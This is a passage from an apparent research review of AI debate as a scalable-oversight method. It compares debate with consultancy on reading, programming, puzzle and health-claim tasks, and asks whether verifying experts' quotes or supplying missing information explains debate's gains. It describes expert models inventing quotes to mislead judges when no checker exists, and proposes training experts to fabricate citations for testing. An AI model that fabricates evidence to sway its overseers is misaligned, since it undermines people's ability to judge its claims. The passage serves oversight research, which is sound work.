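| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

The two small differences are not significant. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the largest Qwen pair was 7.3 points instead of 14.0. In the three successful pairs, debate mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions, and it rarely made them reject correct ones more often.

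The researchers propose that, for debate to help, the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must test the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. For example, if a critic says that a program fails on a particular input, the judge can work through the program with that input to check the claim. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and judges checked the solutions much less often once a critic was present.

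This is the most direct evidence from these tasks that verification matters to debate. A second expert's objection seems to help only if the judge can confirm that it is sound. In a QuALITY debate, the judge can't test a quote without the checker, so by analogy the checker might make an opponent's objections more useful. But the evidence is thin because there are only five pairs, and in each pair the two conditions were either both met or both failed. A competent critic might therefore explain the gains even if the judge's checking contributed nothing. The judges here also checked claims by reasoning, which is very different from reading a verification mark.

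Rebuttals again made no measurable difference. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first assessment. Similarly, double consultancy achieved most of debate's advantage on QuALITY.

The two sets of results disagree less than they appear to. The later study used mostly stronger models and harder tasks, and macro-F1 gives more weight to catching errors than accuracy does. The judges in the earlier experiments may also not have met the two conditions, but nobody has measured this.

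### Missing information or missing checks

The main alternative to the verification explanation is that debate helps because two opposed experts reveal more of the information the judge lacks than one expert does. Two findings support this. Debate's lead over consultancy on QuALITY weakens when the judge can read the passage. And in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, the choice of debater affected judge accuracy more on hidden-article tasks than on closed ones, perhaps because judges without the article depend more on what the debaters write.

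The study also objects that the judge's situation in the QuALITY design is artificial, because the judge can see only short verified quotes. It argues that future AI systems will probably surpass people in reasoning and knowledge, not only in access to a document, and that people overseeing them may not have a tool like the quote checker. In support, it interprets Khan and colleagues' test of quotes alone as a sign that verification contributes more to accuracy than argument does. But that test did not separate the effect of the quotes from the effect of verifying them.

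Carro and colleagues likewise prefer setups where the debater is more capable overall than the judge, with a strong model debating before a layperson or weaker model, to setups where the debater's only advantage is access to information the judge lacks. They say the earlier experiments gave debaters access to "ground-truth answers", but this is an overstatement, because the QuALITY debaters had the story and not the answer key.

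Both explanations predict that debate's lead will shrink when the judge can read the passage, because the judge then needs neither an expert to find the evidence nor a tool to confirm it. The small theoretical model shows how the explanations differ. In that model, turning off the checker let experts invent quotes freely, which removed debate's whole 24-point lead even though the judge was missing the same information as before. If the experts never invented quotes and the judge knew this, the lead would survive without a checker. Missing information would then account for the whole lead, and the verification asymmetry would be zero.

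To tell these cases apart, researchers need tasks where the judge lacks the evidence and has no way to check what the experts present. The table sorts the comparisons accordingly:

| | A tool checks the evidence | No checking tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge lacks the evidence** | Hidden passages: debate usually ahead | COVID-19 claims: debate ahead by about 10 points; unfamiliar science: ahead by about 9, but uncertain |
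| **Judge sees what the experts see** | None of these studies | Mathematics and logic: debate ahead; programming and puzzles: from well behind to well ahead |

The top right cell is the most relevant, and it supports the information explanation. Debate did better than consultancy there even though no tool seems to have checked what the experts wrote. However, the experts may have had little need to invent anything, because GPT-4o had real web sources for both sides. The participants could also compare the arguments with what they already believed about masks and vaccines, whereas a QuALITY judge knows nothing about the story. Both differences would make a checker less necessary than it is when the judge cannot read the story.

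The bottom row complicates both explanations. If debate led only because it supplied missing information, it should not beat consultancy on logic problems that the judge can read in full. A judge may still miss an error in the full text, and a critic who points it out provides something like missing information. But a wrong consultant can also talk the judge out of an answer it would have got right alone, which gives debate a lead even when no evidence is missing.

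Researchers could adapt the COVID-19 study to test directly whether checking quotes helps debate more than consultancy outside fiction. They could run both methods with the same judges, claims and sources, once with the citations unmarked and once with marks showing whether each quoted passage occurs in the source. They would also have to instruct some experts to invent citations, or train them to win without regard to honesty, because checking quotes would make little difference if every expert quoted accurately.
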